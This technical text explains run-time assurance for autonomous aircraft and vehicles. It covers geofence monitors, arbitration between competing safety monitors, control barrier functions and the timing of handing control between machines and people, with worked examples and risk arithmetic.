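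The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project (Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery) has no human in the loop. It studies the feasibility of carrying cargo at low altitude over unpopulated land, where a crash would endanger few people. A monitor compares the aircraft's position with a *geofence*, a virtual boundary around the permitted area, and ends the flight if the aircraft crosses it, so that the aircraft cannot continue over a populated area. The time available is the flying time from the trigger to the nearest houses, minus the time the aircraft needs to come down.

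ALAADy protects the people below, if necessary by sacrificing the aircraft. This makes the recovery function easier to assure, because it doesn't have to land the aircraft anywhere in particular, but it also means the system can't be used to carry passengers. The 2017 edition of F3269 distinguished *temporary* recovery, after which control returns to the complex function, from *terminal* recovery, which lasts until the flight is over. With terminal recovery, a false alarm means losing the aircraft. The protection could also fail if the position is wrong, the map is outdated, or a group of hikers is on land that the map shows as empty. A pilot might see the hikers, which is the kind of resilience that Neogi and colleagues want designers to preserve.

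| Arrangement | Who detects and decides | Who recovers | Time available | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guards a person: ground collision avoidance | Monitor | Autopilot, then control returns to the pilot | The last moments in which the aircraft can still avoid the ground | Wrong terrain or position data; other hazards |
| Machine guards a machine, with a pilot behind both: learning autopilot | Monitor, then pilot | Automatic recovery function, then pilot | For the pilot, whatever the automatic recovery has left | A fault that affects both layers; a pilot who notices too late |
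| Person guards a machine: neural controller in flight tests | Safety pilot | Safety pilot | From the first visible trouble to the last recoverable state, including reaction time | Distraction; late recognition; poor view or lost link |
| Machine guards a machine, with nobody in the loop: ALAADy | Monitor | Automatic termination of the flight | Flying time to the populated area, minus the time needed to come down | Wrong position or map; people where the map shows none |

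### Several monitors, one output

Each of these arrangements guards against one main kind of problem, but a real aircraft faces several. Suppose a drone has rocks on its left and another aircraft on its right. The terrain monitor recommends a right turn and the traffic monitor recommends a left turn. If both recommendations reached the controls, they might cancel out and send the drone straight ahead, or the drone might swing between them. F3269 therefore requires the safety monitor to select exactly one source at any time, and the switch to pass on only that source's output. When monitors could give conflicting recommendations, an *arbitrator* must choose between them according to clear priorities.

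F3269 puts the arbitrator inside the safety monitor, but Nagarajan and colleagues accept that other designers may put it in the switch. The standard does not prescribe the priorities, though it mentions choosing the recovery function with the lowest-risk outcome. Nagarajan and colleagues wanted more research on arbitration, and they had good reason to. F3269 calculates RTA coverage for a system with several monitors and recovery functions as

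$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right)$$

where $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of operating points that recovery function $i$ can handle, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set of points at which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour. The formula first pools all the recovery functions and all the monitors, and then finds where the pools overlap. Read literally, it could count a point as covered because one monitor can detect approaching terrain there and one recovery function can handle a low battery. The designer still has to check that each monitor can call a recovery function that solves the problem it has found.

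Several monitors can also watch for the same problem. Collins Aerospace demonstrated this on an aircraft taxiing along a runway, where a neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images. One monitor used satellite navigation to estimate how far the aircraft had strayed, another used conventional image processing, and a third used inertial measurements. A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence. Depending on the predicted error, the system let the aircraft continue, slowed it down or stopped it. Slowing gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some needless stops.

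To provoke failures, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and then ran the aircraft at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep it safe. Choosing between the monitors was fairly easy because they all estimated the same distance. Collins still asked whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

### How NASA ranks competing monitors

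Different hazards are harder to compare because they have no common measurement, so NASA's *Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture* (EVAA) supplies one. The project grew out of ground collision avoidance for fighters. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog show separate functions for avoiding terrain, other aircraft, obstacles and forbidden airspace. NASA's Mark Skoog explained in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single algorithm covering every hazard would be as hard to certify as an AI system. He compared the separate monitors to a pilot who checks the ground and then the traffic instead of everything at once.

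Each monitor scores how serious the consequence will be if it does not get control. A component called the *moral compass* gives control to the monitor with the highest score. The scores depend on *rules of behaviour*, which developers can replace without changing the rest of the architecture. For example, the rules might score leaving the permitted airspace at 20 and hitting another aircraft at 100. If both are about to happen, the traffic monitor gets control, and the drone turns away from the other aircraft even if that takes it over the boundary.

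The moral compass only compares numbers, so it is easy to verify. The difficult judgement is in setting the scores. EVAA does not prescribe the rules, and Skoog expected a regulator, or whoever has authority over the area, to define them. People therefore still decide whether a drone should hit a roof or a parked car, but they do so months earlier, without seeing either.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a risk-based scheme. Risk usually combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, but Skoog's description includes only the consequence. Ranking by consequence alone is reasonable if every monitor triggers only when harm is almost certain. If some monitors trigger earlier than others, a remote chance of a terrible outcome could take priority over the near-certain loss of the drone.

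If one monitor has complete control, its manoeuvre to avoid the rocks may worsen the conflict with the other aircraft. A design that adjusts commands instead of switching between command sources might avoid this. Hobbs, in an article from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explains that optimisation can satisfy several safety constraints at once. This method could search for a path that avoids both the rocks and the aircraft, but it would probably be harder to verify than the moral compass.

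Hook and Skoog list other departures from the 2017 standard. EVAA's monitors request a manoeuvre, which a separate component translates for an existing autopilot, so developers do not have to build a new trusted controller. An *integrity manager* checks the system's health and the consistency of its data. EVAA also has a second switch for emergencies, which lets the safety monitors keep working when the aircraft's condition deteriorates, because a drone making a forced landing still has to avoid other aircraft.

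By 2021 EVAA was using the same collision-avoidance code for terrain, aircraft, obstacles and airspace. Skoog said this made new hazards quick to add, and estimated that his team could have weather avoidance running in simulation within four weeks. Reuse also leaves less code to verify. But a mistake in the shared code could make several monitors fail at once. *GURU* describes the same weakness in identical copies. Separate monitors divide up the logic, but they protect independently only if their implementations also differ.

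The evidence for EVAA comes largely from simulation. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, NASA's report on the project, explains that the team moved from flight tests to linked simulators because of the pandemic. In those simulators, EVAA ran multiple monitors and resolved priority conflicts between them. These results support the claim that the arbitration works as designed, but they don't show whether the rules would produce acceptable choices in a real emergency.

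### Working relationships as patterns

An arbitrator can choose the right manoeuvre and still leave people confused about what the aircraft is doing. NASA JPL's *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022) therefore aimed to improve the part of EVAA that communicates its situation and intentions to people. This communication is hard to show in an RTA diagram, where arrows stand for data and commands. The diagram can show a pilot receiving control, but not whether anyone asked the pilot first or who can reverse the decision.

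*Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, by Shively, Brandt and colleagues, diagrams the working relationships in a NASA concept for airliners with one pilot on board. A dispatcher on the ground would share some of the work, and a ground pilot would join if the flight needed more help. The diagrams show human operators, *cognitive agents* (machines capable of some judgement) and simpler automated tools, connected by links that can be supervisory, cooperative or for communication only.

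Their first case is a fuel leak on a flight from San Francisco to Boston. A tool alerts the pilot and dispatcher to an imbalance between the tanks. The pilot asks the onboard automation to diagnose the fault and then to manage the fuel, so the researchers redraw the automation as an agent under the pilot's supervision. The pilot and dispatcher cooperate on the decision to divert, and the dispatcher delegates the planning to another agent on the ground. The pilot then has the onboard agent agree on the new route with air traffic control.

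Almost the same diagram describes a second flight, which has to avoid a thunderstorm. This time the pilot negotiates with air traffic control directly. When the controller imposes a six-minute delay, the onboard agent suggests two ways to meet it. Slowing down would save fuel but give the storm more time to grow or move, while flying past the storm and then holding would burn more fuel.

A third case differs from the first two because the agent, which the pilot has been supervising, begins to supervise the pilot. On the approach to Washington, at 424 feet, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and turns north towards the White House instead of south. The agent calculates the point of no return and warns the pilot that it will lock them out if they have not corrected course by then. The pilot does nothing, so the agent takes control, alerts the dispatcher and corrects the course.

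In RTA terms, this is a machine guarding a person. The pilot is the primary controller, the agent contains the monitor and the recovery function, and the point of no return determines the trigger threshold. The teaming diagram shows the same event as a small change to one link. Shively and colleagues concluded that their patterns needed to include authority, because the diagrams only implied it through delegation and did not show how much each agent had.

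They experimented with labels to make the relationships more exact, partly because they had spent a long time debating which machines were agents and which were tools. They placed the agent managing the fuel leak at level 9 of the ten-level automation scale, where it informs the pilot only if it judges this necessary. They also found that "cooperative" covered two relationships. A pilot and a ground operator may search together for the best diversion airport, or an agent may list the options while a person strikes some out and sets new criteria. The second needs a more structured exchange of information, but both had the same symbol.

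Designers need both kinds of diagram. The teaming pattern doesn't show assurance levels or timing, so it would look the same if the agent that locks out the pilot were an unverified neural network. The RTA diagram would show them but could easily omit the dispatcher, who Shively and colleagues assume can return control to the pilot. The White House is less than 30 seconds from the turn, so a dispatcher who misjudged the pilot's intentions could undo the protection and leave no time to correct the mistake.

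## Calculating the boundary at which control must move

The agent that locks out the pilot near Washington needs the location of the point of no return. Engineers find such a point by working out which states the vehicle can still recover from. A *state* is the set of numbers, such as position and speed, that they need to predict what the vehicle will do next.

Hobbs and colleagues use a car driving towards a wall as an example. The *constraint set* contains every state that obeys the safety rule right now, so the car is in it as long as it has not hit the wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set, even though it cannot stop in time.

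A *safe set* is a part of the constraint set that excludes the states from which a crash is unavoidable. It is *forward invariant*, which means that a car that starts in the set can stay in it forever using only the brakes and engine it has. One car can have several safe sets, because hard braking can prevent a crash from some states where gentle braking cannot. The largest achievable safe set is the *viability kernel*. A car outside the kernel will hit the wall whether a person or a machine is driving.

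In symbols, let $\varphi(x)$ be zero or more whenever the state $x$ obeys the rule. The constraint set $C_A$, and the property that makes a set $C_S$ inside it safe, are then

$$C_A = \{x : \varphi(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \ \text{ for all } t \ge t_0.$$

For the car, $x_1$ is the position in metres, with the wall at zero and negative values in front of it, and $x_2$ is the speed towards the wall. Suppose the car can brake or accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. It needs $x_2^2/2$ metres to stop and has $-x_1$ metres left, so it can avoid the wall when

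$$h(x) = -2x_1 - x_2^2 \ge 0 \qquad (x_2 > 0).$$

For a car moving forwards, these states are the viability kernel. At a distance of 8 metres, $h = 16 - x_2^2$, so the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second.

### What a slow fallback costs

The formula assumes braking starts at once. If the fallback takes $\tau$ seconds to react and the car holds its speed $v$ in the meantime, the car needs $v\tau + v^2/2$ metres to stop. An automatic brake might take 0.1 seconds to react and a person 2 seconds, though measured human response times vary widely.

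Assuming constant speed is optimistic when the primary controller may be faulty. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, instead assume that the controller gives the worst possible command until the switch moves. For the car, that command is full acceleration towards the wall.

| Fallback | Delay | Highest safe speed at 8 metres, if speed stays constant during the delay | The same, if the car accelerates fully during the delay |
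|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal brake | none | 4.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| Automatic brake | 0.1 s | 3.9 m/s | 3.8 m/s |
| Person | 2 s | 2.5 m/s | 0.9 m/s |

Making a person the fallback therefore lowers the permitted speed at this distance by more than a third, or by more than half if the car might be accelerating. An automatic brake could still stop a car travelling at 3 metres per second in time, so that speed is forbidden only because a person has to do the braking. The reduction is smaller at longer distances. At 200 metres, a two-second delay at constant speed lowers the limit only from 20 to about 18 metres per second.

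When a person drives and an automatic brake is the fallback, the only delay that matters is the brake's. The person can therefore stay in control almost up to the edge of the viability kernel, as a pilot can with a ground collision avoidance system.

The same arithmetic limits how much a person can help as a backup to an automatic recovery function. At 4 metres per second, the automatic brake has to trigger 8.4 metres from the wall, but a person needs 16 metres. If the brake triggers at 8.4 metres and fails, there is too little distance left for the person to stop in time.

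Near the boundary, even a short delay can cause many more collisions. In the driving simulations of *RoG-DAgger* (2026), an expert took over from a driving system in training when the system was heading for a collision. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the collision rate from 11.1% to 28.0%, while taking over earlier than the default brought no clear improvement. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) recommends giving drivers more time than they are predicted to need to take over, since the situations where they need longer are often also harder to handle.

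Some hazards develop too quickly for any buffer to give a person time to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) assigns many contact, balance and collision hazards to automatic protection for this reason. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the machine needs a safe way to wait if the handover takes longer than the remaining margin allows. Stopping may not be safe, since a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

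### Placing the trigger threshold

The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set. Peterson and colleagues set the trigger threshold by constructing three regions, each inside the one before. They number the regions Type I to Type III, but descriptive names are easier to follow.

- The **operating limits** enclose the states in which the aircraft itself is safe, with a margin for uncertainty.
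- The **recoverable region** contains the states from which the recovery function can reach a stable condition within a set time, without leaving the operating limits on the way.
- The **permitted region** contains the states from which no command, however bad, can take the aircraft out of the recoverable region before the monitor is able to act.

The monitor transfers control when the aircraft leaves the permitted region. Even in the worst case, the aircraft is still in the recoverable region at that point.

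Their example is an electric air taxi that lands automatically beside a wall. The recovery function stops it in mid-air within two seconds. The taxi must stay 100 feet from the wall and out of *vortex ring state*, in which a rotor descends into its own wake and the aircraft can drop sharply. The monitor runs ten times a second, so the delay is 0.1 seconds. If the taxi is descending close to vortex ring state, a mistaken command to accelerate forwards and down for 0.1 seconds is enough to put it in that state.

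To find the threshold, engineers calculate the smallest margin that the aircraft would have left:

$$m(s) = \min_{u}\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} D\big(R(\sigma(s,u,\tau),\,t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(s,u,\tau)$ is the state the aircraft reaches from state $s$ after command $u$ has acted for the delay $\tau$, and $R$ is the aircraft's state $t$ seconds into the recovery, which lasts up to $T$ seconds. $D$ is the distance to the operating limits, positive inside them and negative outside. The monitor switches when $m(s)$ falls to zero.

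Searching for the worst command is slow, so Peterson and colleagues did it in advance for many simulated states and fitted a polynomial to the results. The mean squared error was below 1 in 10,000. Even with a low average error, one state with the wrong sign could leave the primary controller in charge of an aircraft that can no longer be saved. They suggest forcing the polynomial to have the right sign at every simulated state, then testing it on new simulations concentrated near the boundary. Their point-mass model of the taxi left out aerodynamics and the time its actuators need to respond, so the example demonstrates the method but does not give a threshold for a real aircraft. They also found that defining such boundaries would take substantial effort, which offsets some of the work that run-time assurance saves elsewhere.

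A threshold set without calculating whether recovery is still possible can trigger too late. In *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025), an automated copilot takes over from a human driver when a risk score passes a set value. The system failed in 7% of simulated cases and 13% of real ones. In simulation, the main cause was that on sharp bends the score passed the threshold only when the copilot could no longer recover. On the real vehicle, a lag of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in estimating the vehicle's state made this worse.

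### Computing the boundary in advance or during operation

The air taxi's polynomial and the car's $h$ are *explicit* boundaries. Engineers work out the formula for each one beforehand, and the monitor only has to evaluate it. This check takes little computation, but finding the formula can take a great deal of work.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for finding the states from which the worst possible disturbance can force a violation, whatever the controller does. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On a grid with 100 values for each variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 points, while an aircraft model with eight variables gives 10 quadrillion. For problems with two or three variables, *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) reports a solver that recomputes the boundary 27 to 66 times a second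 on a small onboard computer, which is fast enough to follow changing wind. For larger systems, engineers usually settle for a simpler shape that fits inside the true safe set and leaves out some safe states.

A monitor can use an *implicit* boundary without anyone writing down its shape. Before passing on a command, the monitor simulates the recovery from the state that the command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated path obeys the constraint throughout and ends in a *backup set*, a small region where the vehicle is already known to be safe indefinitely. A car's backup set might be standing still in front of the wall, and an aeroplane's might be circling in clear air. The simulation can be short because it only has to reach the backup set, and the guarantee still has no time limit.

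Implicit boundaries suit complex vehicles and changing surroundings, since a new obstacle requires only a new simulation. However, the monitor needs more computing power during operation, and errors in the forecast grow as it extends further ahead. The simulation also checks only selected moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them. It can find only the escapes it tries, so a monitor that simulates only braking will judge a crash into a wall unavoidable even if the car could steer round it.

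The length of the forecast also matters. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested horizons from 1 to 8 for a monitor that checks whether a car can still complete its journey. The monitor reacted too late with horizons of 1 and 2, and a horizon of 4 gave the best overall compromise. On journeys without faults, the false rejection rate rose from 1% at a horizon of 1 to 11% at 6, then fell to 2% at 8. That drop makes it hard to derive a general rule from this benchmark.

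Hobbs and colleagues point out that with an implicit boundary, the program that plans recoveries does not have to be trustworthy. The monitor checks each plan and keeps the latest one that passes. If a later plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the stored plan to the backup set. Even a neural network could propose recoveries, as long as the checking and execution of the plan are assured.

A human fallback fits this approach less well, because the monitor would have to simulate the person. The designer can assume a delay followed by a standard manoeuvre, but the forecast is wrong if the pilot hesitates longer than assumed or turns the other way.

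### Replacing the command or adjusting it

Once the boundary is known, the system needs a rule for what to do near it. The Simplex architecture uses a switch. In its simplest form, with $u_b$ as the recovery function's command and $\varepsilon$ as a safety margin, the rule is

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_b & \text{if } h(x) \le \varepsilon \\ u_{des} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues gives this condition as $h(x) \ge \varepsilon$, which appears to be a misprint. As written, the condition would engage the backup deep inside the safe set and release it at the boundary, which is the opposite of what the tutorial explains.

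For the car, setting $\varepsilon = 1$ makes braking start half a metre early at any speed. At constant speed, that half metre covers a 0.1-second delay only up to 5 metres per second, so a fixed margin cannot replace including the delay in the boundary.

An *active set invariance filter* changes the command as little as possible instead of replacing it. At every moment it solves a small optimisation problem:

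$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

$U$ is the set of commands the vehicle can carry out. The first two terms of the constraint add up to the rate at which $h$ changes. $L_f h$ is the part due to the vehicle's existing motion, and $L_g h\,u$ is the part due to the command. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. The constraint therefore lets $h$ fall quickly far from the boundary, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. If $U$ always contains a command that satisfies the constraint, $h$ is a *control barrier function*.

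For the car, the constraint is $-2x_2(1+u) + \alpha(h) \ge 0$. The table shows what happens 8 metres from the wall when the driver demands full acceleration, with $\alpha(h) = h$ for the filter and $\varepsilon = 1$ for the switch. Positive commands accelerate the car and negative ones brake it.

| Speed | $h$ | Command from the switch | Command from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 12 | +1 | +1 |
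| 3 m/s | 7 | +1 | +0.17 |
| 3.5 m/s | 3.75 | +1 | −0.46 |
| 4 m/s | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switch. At 3.5 metres per second it is already braking a car that the switch would still leave alone, so it is minimally invasive only with respect to its own constraint. A steeper $\alpha$ would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt.

Distance to the wall does not work as $h$, because the pedals change the car's speed first and its position only later. The command would not appear in the constraint, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues also advise keeping a backup controller in case the optimisation finds no solution.

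### Barrier functions with a person in control

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of barrier-function protection with a human pilot as the primary controller. The team flew a modified F-16 in September 2024 and completed 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. The system defined the boundary implicitly by simulating a level 180-degree turn, which would take the aircraft away from a geofence without changing its altitude.

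They avoided the optimisation because the derivatives it needs are costly to compute for an aircraft model with eight state variables. Their system blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u_{act} = (1-\lambda)\,u_{des} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Far inside the safe set, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary it is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the boundary the blending becomes noticeable. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. The blend is simpler than the optimisation, but because $\lambda$ in this formula depends only on the aircraft's state, the blend also alters commands near the boundary that were already safe.

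Blending a person's commands with a machine's can be dangerous without such a boundary. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) note in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* that a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe, so they apply the barrier constraint after blending. For example, if a person steers a robot arm to the left of an obstacle and the machine steers it to the right, the average goes straight into the obstacle. Singletary and colleagues instead give the backup full control at the boundary.

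In aircraft, a filter that alters the flight controller's output can weaken the controller's robustness, according to *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026). The paper proposes filtering the reference command entering the controller instead, which leaves the existing control law unchanged and makes the filter easier to add to older aircraft.

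The constraint can also apply to the operator's workload. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a filter adjusts the machine's assistance to keep workload within limits derived from a model of the same operator working without help, so the assistance cannot shift those limits. The optimisation always has a solution because the automation is allowed to disengage. This guarantee is useful only for tasks that the operator can manage alone, which do not include controlling eight rotors by hand.

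People may also care how a filter intervenes, even when two designs are equally safe. *Safety with Agency* (2025) compared a filter that ignores the driver's input during an intervention with one that changes that input as little as possible, in a study of 83 drivers in a racing simulator.

### Giving control back

A switch that transfers control also needs a rule for returning it. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears. A *latched* system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a decision by a human operator.

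Unlatched switches tend to chatter. According to the car's formula, full braking keeps $h$ constant. If the real brakes are slightly stronger than modeled, $h$ creeps above the threshold and the driver gets control back. The driver accelerates, $h$ falls, and the brakes come on again, perhaps several times a second. This can wear out the actuators and make the ride unpleasant. It also gives the driver control for periods too short to be useful.

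*Hysteresis* reduces chattering by setting the release threshold further inside the safe set than the trigger threshold. This works well when the recovery moves the vehicle away from the boundary, as when a drone turns back from a geofence. But if the car began braking at $h = 1$ and released control at $h = 4$, it would stop half a metre from the wall without reaching the release threshold, and the driver would remain locked out. It would be better to release control once the car has stopped.

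A filter largely avoids chattering because its output changes smoothly, though it usually needs more computation than a switch.

### Allowing for errors in the model

All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model. In the F-16 tests, Singletary and colleagues limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. In their model, keeping the command within those limits also kept the actual load within them. In flight, the load briefly exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, which they attributed to actuator dynamics. They still counted every test point as a success, which is reasonable for a comfort limit set well below what the aircraft can withstand. If the limit were there to keep the aircraft from hitting a wall, a similar overshoot could cause a collision.

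Engineers can allow for such errors by requiring the system to stay safe across a range of possible behaviour. If the car's brakes might be 20% weaker than specified, the highest safe speed at 8 metres falls from 4 to about 3.6 metres per second. A robust barrier function applies the same idea to disturbances such as wind, requiring the command to satisfy the constraint for every disturbance in the range. When that range has flat sides, the filter has to check only its corners, because the disturbance enters the constraint linearly. With an implicit boundary, the monitor simulates a spreading set of possible paths instead of one.

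A wider range protects against more errors but makes the permitted region smaller, so the fallback intervenes more often. It does not protect against effects the engineers did not think to include.

### Working out RTA coverage

These calculations give the limits a designer needs for RTA coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues begin with the full range of conditions in which the complex function is meant to work, described by relevant quantities such as speed, sensor range or control authority. The designer then checks whether each operating point has a suitable monitor and recovery function.

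Suppose the car from the earlier example drives itself and must stop for any obstacle its sensor detects. The highest speed at which it can do so depends on the sensor's range, the grip of the road and who does the braking. The figures below assume the car holds a constant speed during the same delays as before.

| Condition | Sensor range | Maximum braking | Limit with automatic brake | Limit with a person as fallback |
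|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 30 m | 1 m/s² | 7.6 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| Fog | 10 m | 1 m/s² | 4.4 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| Clear and icy | 30 m | 0.5 m/s² | 5.4 m/s | 4.6 m/s |
| Sensor failed | none | any | not covered | not covered |

At 7 metres per second in clear, dry weather, with a person as the fallback, the car has a gap in coverage. The manufacturer could close the gap with an automatic brake or a sensor with a range of at least 38.5 metres. Otherwise it has to limit the car to 6 metres per second.

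The monitor must also be able to determine which row applies. If it cannot measure the road's grip, the designer has to apply the icy-road limit all year.

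## Building the monitor, the switch and the recovery function

A protective scheme needs working parts as well as a correct calculation. A rule that lowers a car's safe speed on ice does not help if the car cannot detect ice or if its brakes fail when the monitor triggers them. Brat and Pai recommend five characteristics for the whole scheme. It should be *simple*, meaning easier to specify and check than the system it observes. It should be *benign*, meaning it does its job, does nothing else and does not interfere harmfully with that system. It should be *realizable*, meaning engineers can write a valid specification and implement it correctly, and *verifiable*, meaning they can show they have done so. Finally, it should be *dependable*, meaning it has any other qualities its use requires, such as availability, robustness and security.

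Simplicity saves little work at first. Peterson and colleagues counted 880 software assurance activities for their air taxi by the conventional route and 848 with run-time assurance (RTA), a saving of under 4%. They estimated a larger saving for a later, hypothetical update to the advanced controller, with up to seven times fewer activities, assuming the monitor would need no new validation. Whether that assumption is safe depends on what the monitor observes.

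### Checking the inputs

The monitor is only as reliable as its data. Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple checks. One looks for a missing "heartbeat", the regular signal that a working component sends. The other rejects values outside a plausible range. An altimeter stuck at 300 feet could pass both, so the input manager also has to compare sources. If two altimeters disagree, at least one is wrong, but the manager can't determine which. A third can identify the faulty one, unless two have failed in the same way. In Boeing's 737 MAX, a false reading from one sensor was enough to make the software push the nose down.

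Satellite navigation receivers make such comparisons with a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which Brat and Pai count as a form of RTA. A receiver needs distances to four satellites to work out its position. A fifth lets it check whether the distances agree, and a sixth usually lets it identify a faulty one.

Readings from different sources also differ in age. If a drone flies at 10 metres per second, a position that is half a second old is off by 5 metres.

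The designer must decide what happens when a check fails. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty inertial navigation system, which could lead a ground collision avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16's system therefore does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed. That makes sense because a pilot is still flying the aircraft. A drone without a pilot would have only its unverified network left to fly it, so it needs a recovery that works without the missing data, such as a slow descent when it loses its position data.

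Fenn and colleagues examine another option, which replaces a learned estimate, such as the grip of the road, with a worst-case value whenever the estimate is too uncertain. The car could then drive faster on dry days and keep to the icy-road limit when the grip is uncertain. But the design relies on the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, which can be low even when the network is wrong. Fenn and colleagues also doubt that the approach would be acceptable for critical aviation functions, because it gives up safety margin when conditions look favourable.

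### Choosing what to observe

Brat and Pai list four kinds of problem a monitor can check for. The table applies them to the delivery drone from the first example.

| What the monitor observes | Warning sign | A danger it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and surroundings | The camera image is darker than any the network was trained on | An ordinary-looking image that the network misreads |
| Internal computation | The program skips a step or overruns its time limit | A wrong answer that the program reaches in the proper way |
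| Outputs | The network commands a turn too tight for the drone | A gentle turn towards the town |
| Vehicle behaviour | The drone is about to run out of stopping distance | A crane that is missing from the monitor's map |

These run in order from the camera to the drone's motion. A monitor that checks images leaves the most time to act, but many of its alarms will be needless because the network may work well even on a dark image. A monitor that checks the drone's motion raises fewer needless alarms but leaves the least time to act.

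Motion is also easier to specify. A program can calculate whether the drone is within 25 metres of the town, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for which images the network will misread. Fenn and colleagues point out that the network can fail on inputs that resemble its training data, and that such inputs are inherently unexpected. A monitor can, however, combine several kinds of evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes one that checks whether the assumptions behind the verification still hold, whether the vehicle still meets its safety conditions, and whether it is approaching a region where it has failed in tests.

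Timing errors can make an otherwise valid check unreliable. Fenn and colleagues warn that a network on fast, specialised hardware may fall out of sync with its monitor, which could then compare a new command with an old image.

The monitor in Peterson and colleagues' air taxi assumes the worst possible command, so updating the controller does not undermine it. A monitor tuned to recognise one network's mistakes may miss those of its replacement, in which case part of the sevenfold saving would not be real. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) therefore calls for checking detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together after a change to the controller, monitor or backup. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) finds that a widely used certification pattern violates the conditions under which a safety case can rest on the monitor alone.

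### Causes that disable the controller and its protection together

Brat and Pai recommend that conditions which make the observed system fail should not also disable the monitor or the recovery function. Suppose the complex function misbehaves dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the protection fails on one demand in 10,000. A dangerous misbehaviour then gets past the protection once in 10 million hours, but only if the two failures are independent.

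Now suppose that some misbehaviours have a cause that also disables the protection. If $\lambda$ is the rate of misbehaviour, $c$ is the share with such a common cause, and $p$ is the chance that the protection fails for its own reasons, the residual rate is

$$r = \lambda\,[\,c + (1-c)\,p\,].$$

| Share of misbehaviours that also disable the protection | Chance that the protection otherwise fails | Residual rate per hour |
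|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5 million |

A 1% overlap makes dangerous failures about a hundred times more frequent. On the FAA's scale for airliners, that moves the rate from what is acceptable for a hazardous failure to roughly what is acceptable for a major one. Making the protection ten times more reliable in other respects barely helps.

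Testing can hardly show that the overlap is small enough. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.01%, engineers would have to observe about 30,000 misbehaviours, none of which disabled the protection. At one misbehaviour per 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of operation. Simulation is quicker, but it includes only the common causes that somebody thought to simulate. Engineers therefore have to base the case for independence mostly on the design and trace everything that the two sides share.

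Some shared parts are easy to overlook. Camera images usually pass through software that cleans them up before the network uses them. If the monitor uses the same cleaned-up images, neither it nor the network can detect an obstacle that the software has cropped out. Fenn and colleagues understand why a designer might be tempted to share the images, but the designer must either raise the software to the monitor's assurance level or give the monitor its own processing. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in a safety filter that shares the planner's corrupted camera stream, its map or its internal estimate of the surroundings. Maps are especially awkward because programs from different teams, running on separate computers, may still load the same file.

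### How false alarms can make a stricter monitor less safe

An independent monitor can still intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose a real hazard arises once in 100,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Even if it never misses a hazard, about 100 of every 101 interventions will be unnecessary.

Even with a good monitor, most interventions can be unnecessary, because real hazards are so rare. If the monitor checks the situation ten times a second and raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours, it is wrong once in 36 million checks. For half its interventions to be necessary, it could raise only one false alarm in 3.6 billion checks. A pilot who flies 10,000 hours with this monitor can expect ten false alarms and has about a one in ten chance of meeting the real hazard.

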